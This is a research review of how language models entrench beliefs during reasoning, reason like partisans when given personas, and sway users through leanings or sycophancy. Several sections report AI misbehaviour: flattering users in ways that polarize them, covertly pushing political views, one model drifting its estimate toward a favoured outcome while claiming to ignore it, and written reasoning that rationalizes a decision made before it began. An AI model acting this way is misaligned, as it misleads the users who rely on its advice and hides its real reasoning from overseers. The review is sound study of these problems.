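They simulated such a reasoner, added measurement error, and got a score of −0.035. Their correction brought the score back to about zero. It replaces part of the calculation with the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the measured change.

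He and colleagues didn't make this correction, so random error can't explain their positive scores and has probably made them too small. For example, if the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a measured score of 0.067 corresponds to a true score of about 0.11.

This reassurance depends on the errors at different steps being unrelated, which is doubtful when the judge scores the whole chain at once, because it can see how the reasoning ends before it scores the beginning. Suppose a model starts at 50% on two questions and ends at 30% on one and 70% on the other. A judge that has seen the endings may read slight doubt into the first opening and slight confidence into the second, and score them at 48% and 52%. The model then seems to have moved toward its initial leaning both times, though it had none. The human raters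 followed the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't rule this out. Researchers could check by showing the judge only the text up to each step.

Akke and colleagues' judge did read one round of reasoning at a time, and the scores were negative. Those negative scores may have little to do with hindsight, because the models also received new laboratory results in every round. The study by He and colleagues tested only how models respond to their own reasoning, and it leaves outside evidence for later work. Akke and colleagues think both results are right, because models entrench when they have rich prior knowledge and no data, and overreact when data arrive. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and calculations, so a fair comparison would need to test the same models on the same questions, with and without new evidence.

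### Entrenchment and accuracy

If the first guesses were just too cautious, models that drifted further should have become more accurate. He and colleagues checked accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

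Combinations of model and prompt with larger Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasts, a model with no entrenchment has a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while a mildly entrenched model, with a Martingale Score of 0.04, does worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. This counts against the idea that all of the drift was a sensible correction.

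The evidence isn't strong enough to show that entrenchment caused the errors, although He and colleagues say it did. Each combination supplied only one data point, so there were 18 for chain-of-thought forecasts, and six of these came from the prompt that told models to ignore the other side. That prompt could raise the Martingale Score and make the forecasts worse without one causing the other. He and colleagues also ran analyses that controlled for the prompt and the model, but these still compare averages across few conditions. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, which treats overreaction and entrenchment as the same fault. For paper review, they concede that they didn't demonstrate a link with accuracy, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

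On average, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, except under the prior-conforming prompt. An entrenched model can therefore end up with more accurate beliefs than it started with, though less accurate than they could have been.

Newer forecasting systems show more clearly that confidence and accuracy can grow together. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the beliefs of two models trained as forecasting agents, which look up information as they work. Both became more confident between their first and last recorded beliefs. On 229 questions from one benchmark, one model's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160. This is what one would expect from a cautious first guess followed by useful research, but it doesn't show what the model would have done by reasoning without looking anything up.

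### Models trained to reason

In He and colleagues' main tests, DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model and the only one specifically trained to reason at length. On contested opinions, its chain-of-thought scores averaged 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five models. Extended thinking also nearly eliminated the failure to update that Sadhu and colleagues found in one Qwen model. Two models are too few to show that the training made the difference, and other researchers have found that models trained to reason at length often settle on an answer early.

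Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured whether models settle on an answer before reasoning, without relying on a judge's impression of the text. They cut each chain of reasoning at eleven points from start to end and made the model answer immediately at each one. They counted an answer as settled in advance if the model already gave it most of the time at the start. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, one of them trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. A separate model then searched the chains for logical flaws.

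Reasoning chains in which the model had settled on an answer early contained more flaws. On commonsense questions, they averaged 0.47 flaws each, against 0.17 when agreement with the final answer grew gradually. On legal reasoning, the figures were 5.8 and 4.4, and on the other two benchmarks the difference was about 10%. On commonsense questions, the pattern also held among chains that reached the right answer, so the link between bad reasoning and wrong answers can't fully explain it.

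The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, but Gai and colleagues' example is unconvincing. The question is which idea James might not like, given that he thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model writes that James would probably favor a "control model" and chooses "manual" as the idea he would dislike. As quoted, the answer is consistent with the reasoning. If the flaw-finding model often flagged consistent answers like this one, the counts are less reliable than they look, though a second checker found the same pattern on the commonsense questions.

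A leaning could affect a chain of reasoning at two points. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates them by writing the probability of reasoning R and answer A, given question Q, as a product:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

A model may return to its first impression by writing one-sided reasoning, or by writing balanced reasoning and then drawing the conclusion it already favored. A final answer that contradicts the reasoning would suggest the second. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple account of one-sided reasoning, in which the model picks a hypothesis at the start and is then unlikely to write anything that contradicts it. This account is idealized and incomplete, because models sometimes abandon their first answer.

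Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often models repeat a wrong first answer after reasoning. They had models answer questions directly and then again with full reasoning. On a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-8B's direct answers were wrong 52% of the time, and it repeated 26% of those wrong answers after reasoning. On a test of reasoning about stories, it repeated 62% of its wrong answers. Greater size didn't solve the problem, as a much larger Qwen model repeated 32% and 59% on the same tests.

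Some of this repetition has causes other than attachment to a first impression. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can make the same mistake twice, and if a question has only a few possible answers, two wrong answers will often match by chance. To isolate the effect of the first answer, researchers could start the model's reply with a randomly chosen wrong answer and measure how much more often the model ends with that answer than it otherwise would.

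Models also rarely correct an answer once they have written it down. In *First Try Matters* (2025), eight reasoning models often rechecked their answers to math problems. More than 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many of the answers were already right, so the 90% figure isn't worrying by itself. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at how DeepSeek R1 handled failed answers, and the model's checks fixed only five, all of which had formatting problems.

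Reasoning back to a first impression may be a sensible use of limited computing time. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model already confident of an answer gains little by working it out again from scratch. That is a fair reason to think less about easy questions, but it doesn't justify writing several paragraphs that look like an open inquiry and leave the reader more convinced.

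The leaning may exist before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on reasoning models' internal activity to predict whether they would decide to use a tool, such as a search engine. The classifier could sometimes predict the decision before the first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the decision the other way, behavior changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. If opinions form in the same way, they start forming before the first paragraph, and a method that reads beliefs from text will miss that earlier stage.

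Letting a model think for longer doesn't seem to help much. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, 30 short management scenarios designed to provoke six human biases. Raising the limit on thinking didn't reliably reduce any model's overall bias. In the five scenarios on confirmation bias, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people, but with so few scenarios the result could be chance. The models also used little of the thinking they were allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118.

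Reasoning also doesn't always lead a model back to its first impression. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B to choose between an answer it gave partway through its reasoning and a different one it gave at the end, and it picked the later one more than 95% of the time. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling kind of shift in recent models. They asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet in which the estimate would decide whether money went to a good cause or a bad one.

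In one example, a bet would send the money to a good cause if the model's estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. Most of the models Betley and colleagues tested gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. A Martingale Score could miss this drift completely, because its direction depends on where the money goes, not on the initial estimate.

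## Do language models given a political identity reason like partisans?

When researchers tell a language model to take on a political identity, it gets better at interpreting data that support that side and worse at interpreting data that don't. But models without such an identity don't respond to party endorsements and similar cues the way people do. The partisanship therefore seems to come from the assigned identity, and it is unclear whether it involves anything like motivated reasoning.

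The main evidence on roles comes from Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They gave eight models personas, which are prompt descriptions of who the model should be. The eight personas covered four political and demographic attributes. The models then judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted numerical results on questions such as gun control, two tasks taken from research on people.

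### The gun-control table

The numerical task goes back to *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013), which tested 1,111 American adults. Some of them read about an invented study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The figures below are for a version in which the data favor the ban, as quoted in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024).

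| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one, but two shortcuts can lead readers to the opposite conclusion. They may notice only that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and ignore the cities without one. Or they may compare the 223 with the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose, and forget that far more cities had a ban. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so that the ban looked harmful, or replaced the ban with a skin cream and crime with a rash.

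Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Politics made no real difference to how they read the skin-cream results, but it did affect how they read the results about guns. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people checking an answer only when they dislike it. A supporter of gun control who glances at 223 and 75 gets an unwelcome answer and has a reason to look again, while an opponent welcomes the same answer and can stop there.

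Looking at the data again only helps people who can work out the percentages. Partisans were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side, by 45 percentage points among participants who were good with numbers and by 25 points among those who were worse with them.

Later researchers have found the bias again, but they mostly haven't found that numerical skill increases it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 Americans on gun control and four other issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, regardless of their numerical skill. Yu and Opfer found that skill increased the bias when they grouped people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity.

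### What the personas changed

Dash and colleagues report that models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited their assigned side. This was the largest effect they found rather than a typical one. It is also a relative increase, such as from 40% correct to 76%, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentage-point gaps among people.

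A model could produce this result without any selective checking. If it ignored the numbers and repeated its side's position, it would be right only when the data supported that position. Kahan and colleagues could rule this out for people, because participants who were bad with numbers did worse than the others even when the correct answer suited them. To test this in models, researchers could make the arithmetic harder. A model that checks the numbers would then make mistakes on tables that suit its side, while one that repeats a position would still get them right.

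Models given a persona were up to 9% worse than models without one at telling the true headlines from the false ones. This is weaker evidence of partisanship, because a persona can lower accuracy for other reasons. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that a model told to be a physically disabled person scored an average of 33% lower on reasoning tests than when it was told to be able-bodied, though disability had little to do with the questions. The headline result would show partisan reasoning only if the errors favored the persona's side.

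Dash and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias, but these mostly didn't work. A critical-thinking prompt tested by He and colleagues also had little effect on entrenchment. But when the model has been given a persona, a simpler explanation for the failure is that the prompts conflict. A model told to be both partisan and impartial is still following one of its instructions if it stays in character.

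### Four political experiments without a persona

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, Proma and colleagues took four experiments that political scientists had run on people and repeated them on models, without giving the models an identity. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total.

| Subject | What the researchers varied | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
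| A 2007 energy law | Party endorsements, and whether people expected to justify their party loyalty or their opinion | Thinking about party loyalty moved them toward their party's view |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicized accounts of the science, with or without warnings and corrections | Politicized accounts lowered support, and warnings and corrections raised it again |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | Strength of the arguments, and how divided the parties seemed | They followed their party when the parties seemed polarized |
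| Tax cuts and an education bill | Endorsements, polarization and personal importance | All three affected their opinions or their ratings of arguments |

The ten models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, and included GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most were small or are now out of date. Pate and colleagues gave each model the original information and questions at least 44 times per condition. Where the human results were split by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because models tend to lean left.

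The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if models and people rank the conditions in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Of the 22 comparisons of support, or changes in support, that had enough data, only three had a significantly positive tau. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law.

The models' ratings of arguments were a little closer to people's in the drilling and immigration experiment, with values from 0.23 to 0.52, than in the tax and education experiment, where values ranged from −0.08 to 0.18. The tax and education experiment changed only the political cues, while the drilling and immigration one also changed how strong the arguments were. The models may therefore have shared some of people's reactions to the arguments but almost none of their reactions to the cues. Still, most models didn't consistently rate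 strong arguments above weak ones.

People's opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments more closely than models' opinions did. In the tax and education experiment, the correlation between support for a policy and the rated advantage of the arguments for it was 0.90 among people and at most 0.66 for any model.

Many models often declined to give an opinion. Only three answered enough questions in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered too few to compare its opinions with people's at all. When five of the models were asked for their reasons, they answered more questions, but their opinions matched people's no more closely.

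Low correlations are weak evidence when there are few conditions to rank. Even GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 on the 12 conditions about fracking and nanotubes wasn't statistically significant. But 19 of the 22 comparisons showed no clear resemblance between the models and people, so these models would be poor substitutes for people in this kind of research.

### Why both results can be right

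Dash and colleagues tested whether a model playing a partisan favors that partisan's side. Pate and colleagues mainly tested whether a model with no assigned party reacts to political cues the way a sample of people does. Such a model may have a leaning from training, but mentioning party loyalty in a prompt doesn't assign it a party.

In a test that comes closer to a real conflict, Pate and colleagues repeated the fracking and nanotube experiment with personas that included party, ideology, age and income, in the same proportions as the original participants. Every correlation with the human results was below 0.24. They take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even when the models are given personas.

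That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a single experiment, which measured average support across the whole simulated sample. The average might have stayed the same if simulated Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions. Without personas, the models also supported both technologies in almost every condition, which left little room for a warning or correction to raise support.

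### Imitation, belief or motive

A model given a conservative persona might misread the table because it is imitating how conservatives write, because the persona includes a belief about gun bans, or because it is reasoning toward the answer a conservative would prefer.

The simplest explanation is that the model is imitating a partisan, since a persona prompt is an instruction to imitate. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small models to be left- or right-leaning social media users and asked how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the right-leaning personas averaged 3.4 out of 5 and the left-leaning ones 2.4. For other tweets, both averaged about 3.4. Antelmi and colleagues don't treat these answers as changes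 of belief, and a model could produce them just by predicting what such a user would do.

The imitation may also be inaccurate. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), GPT-4o mini with a full partisan persona assigned every good trait to its own party and every bad one to the other, which made it more polarized than real partisans. Removing parts of the persona eventually made it less polarized than they are, and no version matched people on all three measures. A large persona effect may therefore reflect stereotypes in a model's training text more than how anyone reasons.

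The beliefs that come with an assigned political identity could also distort how a model reads the table. A misreading would still be a mistake, because the task asks only what the table shows, not whether to believe the study. Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's beliefs about each issue, and accounting for them reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Researchers could separate belief from identity more cleanly in a model by telling some copies that they are 80% confident that gun bans raise crime, without mentioning a party.

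In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave some AI agents a persona that believed immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave others one that believed the opposite. They told all the agents, which could write and run their own code, to analyze the same survey data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Among analyses that passed a check for major errors, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views on immigration.

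The agents' political identities affected how they analyzed the data. The two sides' results were nearly the same in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and moved further apart when they chose what to report. When a simple analysis linked immigration to lower support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent accepted the result as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and looked for a correction. A smaller gap remained even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

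Giving models a goal seems to affect their conclusions more than giving them a belief. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that describing a hypothesis to models as plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while telling them to look for analyses that supported it had a much larger effect. Miao and colleagues' agents showed a clear gap from belief alone, perhaps because they had to try so many analyses and so had more results to choose from.

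### Tests that could separate them

One test is to vary whether the prompt gives the model its political identity before or after the evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that the order of information makes no difference to a Bayesian, whereas a motive can only affect how people process what they read after acquiring it. In their experiments on people, learning which party backed a proposal had no more effect before reading about it than afterward, but being assigned a side to argue had more effect beforehand. When people knew their side before reading, those assigned to argue for a proposal were nearly 12% more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7% when they learned their side after reading.

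Researchers could likewise give a model its persona before or after the gun-control table. If the persona only leads the model to add a belief or an act at the end, the order should make no difference. If the persona has more effect when it comes first, it has probably changed how the model reads the table. Models can be sensitive to order for unrelated reasons, so the skin-cream version would be a useful control.

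Another approach is to reverse what the data show. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four recent models this way, without giving them a persona. The models analyzed health records to find out whether an exposure caused throat cancer. In one set of records, the exposure was harmful, but adjusting for later medical visits and medication hid the harm. In another, it was harmless, but the same adjustment made it look dangerous. Within each set, only the exposure's name changed, from alcohol to a COVID-19 vaccine. The models already considered alcohol the likelier cause.

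When the adjustment hid the harm, GLM-5.2 used it in its final answer in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When the adjustment created a false harm, the figures were 0% and 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never used it in either case, so not all capable models do this. Yang calls the reversal suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, because a fixed opinion about the right method wouldn't depend on the result. The models had been told that these measurements came from the follow-up period, and a surprising result doesn't justify ignoring that, though a Bayesian might also distrust a method that gives an implausible answer.

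With personas, researchers could run both sets of records and then give the same analyses to a fresh copy of the model with no role. If the fresh copy picks the right method, the model was able to recognize it, and the role changed its choice. Researchers could also tell the original copy to drop the role and answer again. If it corrected itself immediately, that would suggest it had been acting. If it kept defending the convenient method, that would suggest that the role had affected its judgment or that it was sticking to what it had already written.

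To separate motive from belief, researchers could give a model a persona that hopes for one result but expects another, such as a gun-control campaigner who fears that bans don't work. If the model then read ambiguous evidence as showing that bans work, the persona's belief couldn't be the cause. The model might still be imitating a hopeful person, and its answers alone can't rule that out, because a perfect imitation of motivated reasoning would contain the same mistakes.

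## What happens to people who take advice from a model with a leaning?

People tend to move toward the side a chatbot argues for, even when it isn't their own. But the largest effects come from models that researchers told to take a side. When recent models simply discuss a subject, their effects are usually smaller, and in one large experiment they brought users with opposing views closer together. It makes little difference to someone taking advice whether a model has a leaning or is only imitating a person who does.

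A model with its own leaning pushes all its users toward the same side, which makes their opinions more alike. Users become more polarized if the model is instead sycophantic, meaning it agrees with whoever is asking, because it pushes each of them further toward the side they already favor.

Suppose 50 people are 70% confident that minimum wages reduce employment, and another 50 are 30% confident. Each talks to a chatbot and moves a quarter of the way toward the confidence it expresses.

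| | Believers | Doubters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Leaning chatbot, 80% confident with everyone | 72.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 30 points |
| Strong flatterer, 90% with believers and 10% with doubters | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 points |
| Mild flatterer, 60% with believers and 40% with doubters | 67.5% | 32.5% | 50% | 35 points |

The mildly sycophantic chatbot takes each user's side but expresses less confidence than the user, so the two groups' views move closer together. In this example, sycophancy polarizes people only if the chatbot expresses more confidence in their views than they do.

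Researchers have to look at how each side moved, because the average and the gap can each be misleading on their own. If 80 of the 100 users were believers, the strong flatterer would raise the average from 62% to 65%, which could look like the effect of a leaning. If the doubters ignored the leaning chatbot, only the believers would move, and the gap would grow to 42.5 points.

### Advisers with their own leaning

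Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to GPT-3.5. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be liberal with some people and conservative with others, and left it neutral with the rest.

In one task, people gave their opinions on obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), before and after asking a conservative, liberal or neutral model about them. On conservative causes, Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favorable than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less favorable. On liberal causes, the conservative model lowered support in both parties. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, perhaps because the neutral model had already moved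 both parties in a liberal direction.

In the other task, people played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed the model a first draft, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats advised by the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans advised by the liberal model gave 5.0 points more to education and 3.4 more to welfare, mostly by cutting public safety.

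These were the largest average shifts in each party. Fisher and colleagues also write that people moved further when the model shared their politics, but their budget figures suggest the opposite. The doubters in the invented example likewise move further toward the leaning chatbot than the believers do, because they start further from it.

About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognized that it was biased, but this made no detectable difference to how much it influenced them. Recognizing bias may still help people resist it, since the groups were small and people judged whether the model was biased only after talking to it. The bias may have been hard to resist because it lay mostly in what the models emphasized. All three versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

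Nobody had told these people that the model was following political instructions, and ordinary chatbots may lean much less. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated a model's usual leaning from the effect of such instructions. They measured the leanings of 43 models on a range of issues, then had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models that had leaned clearly left or right on the issue being discussed. They told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic. After three minutes, people said whether they supported the proposal.

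Models instructed to argue had 10.6 percentage points more influence than those without instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. One reason may be that the models' leanings barely showed in conversation. Conversations with uninstructed models ended on the model's measured side 50% of the time, compared with 60% for instructed models. Asking people to choose only between support and opposition could also miss those who became slightly more or less sure.

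People in this experiment moved less when the model argued against their own party, unlike in the budget task. This may be because most Americans already know where their party stands on guns and taxes, whereas few have a settled opinion on covenant marriage. But the budget task also involved familiar issues. Aldahoul and colleagues' pilot had also suggested a different pattern, so they want the result repeated before relying on it.

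*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that a leaning no one had prompted had a small effect on readers' opinions. The 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o write some of its summaries as a historian and teacher, using a prompt that didn't mention politics, and gave it liberal or conservative opinions before it wrote the rest. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

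Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. It shows that GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but not which was closer to a fair account.

The deliberately liberal summaries moved opinion in all three groups by about 0.2 points, so they didn't bring the groups closer together. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. If that pattern is general, a model with a leaning can widen a disagreement when its advice moves only the people who already agree with it.

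### Advisers that side with the user

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models side with a user. The researchers wrote 160 prompts on ten subjects, from abortion to gravity. Each began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified." In half of the prompts, the user then asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged that belief. In the other half, the user only asked either whether the belief was true or whether its opposite was. Every prompt asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano.

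This let them distinguish the effect of explicit framing, where the user says which side to argue, from what they call confirmation bias, where the model sides with a belief the user only mentioned. They counted balanced answers, which don't choose a side, separately. A model that ignored the user would score 50% on the first two measures, because the prompts included each belief and its opposite equally often.

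When users gave explicit instructions, the models gave the answer the user had asked for 59% (Claude) to 84% (Gemini) of the time. When users only stated a belief, the models agreed with it 47% to 57% of the time. Some of the compliance with explicit instructions is harmless, because users who ask for the case for their own view have requested one-sided help. But the instructions were about which evidence to focus on, and the models often changed their verdict as well, even on whether gravity makes objects fall.

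Balanced answers made up at most 11% of responses for any model or subject. The prompts required a yes or no, so this isn't good evidence that models avoid balance in ordinary conversation. The way Adas and colleagues counted these answers also hides some sycophancy. Gemini agreed with the user's stated belief 50.3% of the time, disagreed 42.1% of the time and otherwise gave a balanced answer. They found no bias because they compared only the 50.3% with 50%, even though Gemini agreed more often than it disagreed.

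A model can also give everyone the same verdict but choose different reasons for different users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this and tested how it affects people. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

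With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet after people who had leaned opposite ways talked to it, the gap between their choices shrank by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

The chatbot seems to have acted like the mild flatterer. It mostly supported the user's side, but it probably also raised points the user had overlooked. On questions with a right answer, people's errors also shrank, which suggests they learned something. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning, 77% of its considerations supported that leaning. The gap between people then stayed about the same as with no conversation, because sycophancy pushed them apart just enough to cancel the benefit of the information.

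Few of these decisions involved beliefs that people would defend in an argument. On four political topics, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused this change, while agreement and validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect in this research, so the polarization came from models the researchers had made more sycophantic than usual.

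In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. An unmodified chatbot hindered them and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People did better when they saw random sequences that fit the true rule.

Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers", but a user guesses "three rising even numbers". The chatbot offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. About one in eight random sequences that fit the true rule would be all even, so a user who assumes the chatbot picked at random could give each example a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the narrower guess. Someone who started at 10% confidence would reach 88% after two examples. That calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the assumption behind it is wrong. A chatbot that picks examples to match the guess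 would offer even numbers under either rule, so the real ratio is 1 and the user's confidence should stay at 10%.

This may be why an ordinary chatbot hurt people here but helped them in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. In the number task, people depended on the chatbot for their data, so they learned almost nothing from examples that fit their guess. In the other tasks, they already had a full description of the problem, and even a one-sided conversation could add something useful.

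Sycophancy can also do harm in private disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this work compared sycophantic AI with AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

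### When a chatbot changes minds for good reasons

When an adviser changes people's opinions, it may have distorted their views or taught them something. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to tell the difference by using deliberative polls as a standard. In a deliberative poll, organizers give a representative group of citizens balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, and ask for their opinions before and after.

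Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four earlier American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

Conversations with the models tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as the polls had. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. All six models had similar effects. The match with the polls is some evidence that people were responding to good reasons, but it isn't conclusive. The models and the experts who prepared the briefing materials could share leanings, and a similar change in average opinion doesn't show that people were equally well informed.

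The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations with models, the distance between the parties hardly changed (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but not significantly more than in the travel group. The models therefore seem to have moved both parties in roughly the same direction.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have kept the parties from moving closer together, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to someone who actually holds the opposing view, and people talking privately with a chatbot don't, even if the conversation covers the same arguments.

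A model that firmly takes one side can also correct a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. When a model's leaning is right, making it more neutral could make it less useful. But the experiment doesn't show that models can be trusted to choose which beliefs to correct, since the same ability would let a model spread a false belief. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 moved people in whichever political direction the researchers had chosen.

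### When users' writing trains the next model

A model's influence could grow if its users' writing later becomes training data. Qiu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as the lock-in hypothesis. In their account, a model learns common beliefs from human text and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them and write more text expressing them. The next model learns from that text. Over many rounds, opinions could become less diverse, and false beliefs could become very hard to correct.

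Suppose the developers in the invented example retrain the leaning chatbot after every round of conversations, so that its confidence moves halfway toward its users' new average. The chatbot starts at 80% and the users start at 50%. After one round, the users average 57.5% and the chatbot is at about 69%. Eventually they all settle at 62%, although nobody has learned anything new about minimum wages. The final figure depends only on where everyone started and how quickly they moved. Users may also count the same evidence twice if they take the new model's agreement as independent support for their view, since that agreement partly comes from their own writing.

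Simulations by Qiu and colleagues show that such a loop could reduce diversity under the conditions the researchers chose. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found that diversity fell after new versions came out. That fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users, or change what the same users ask for, without changing anyone's beliefs.

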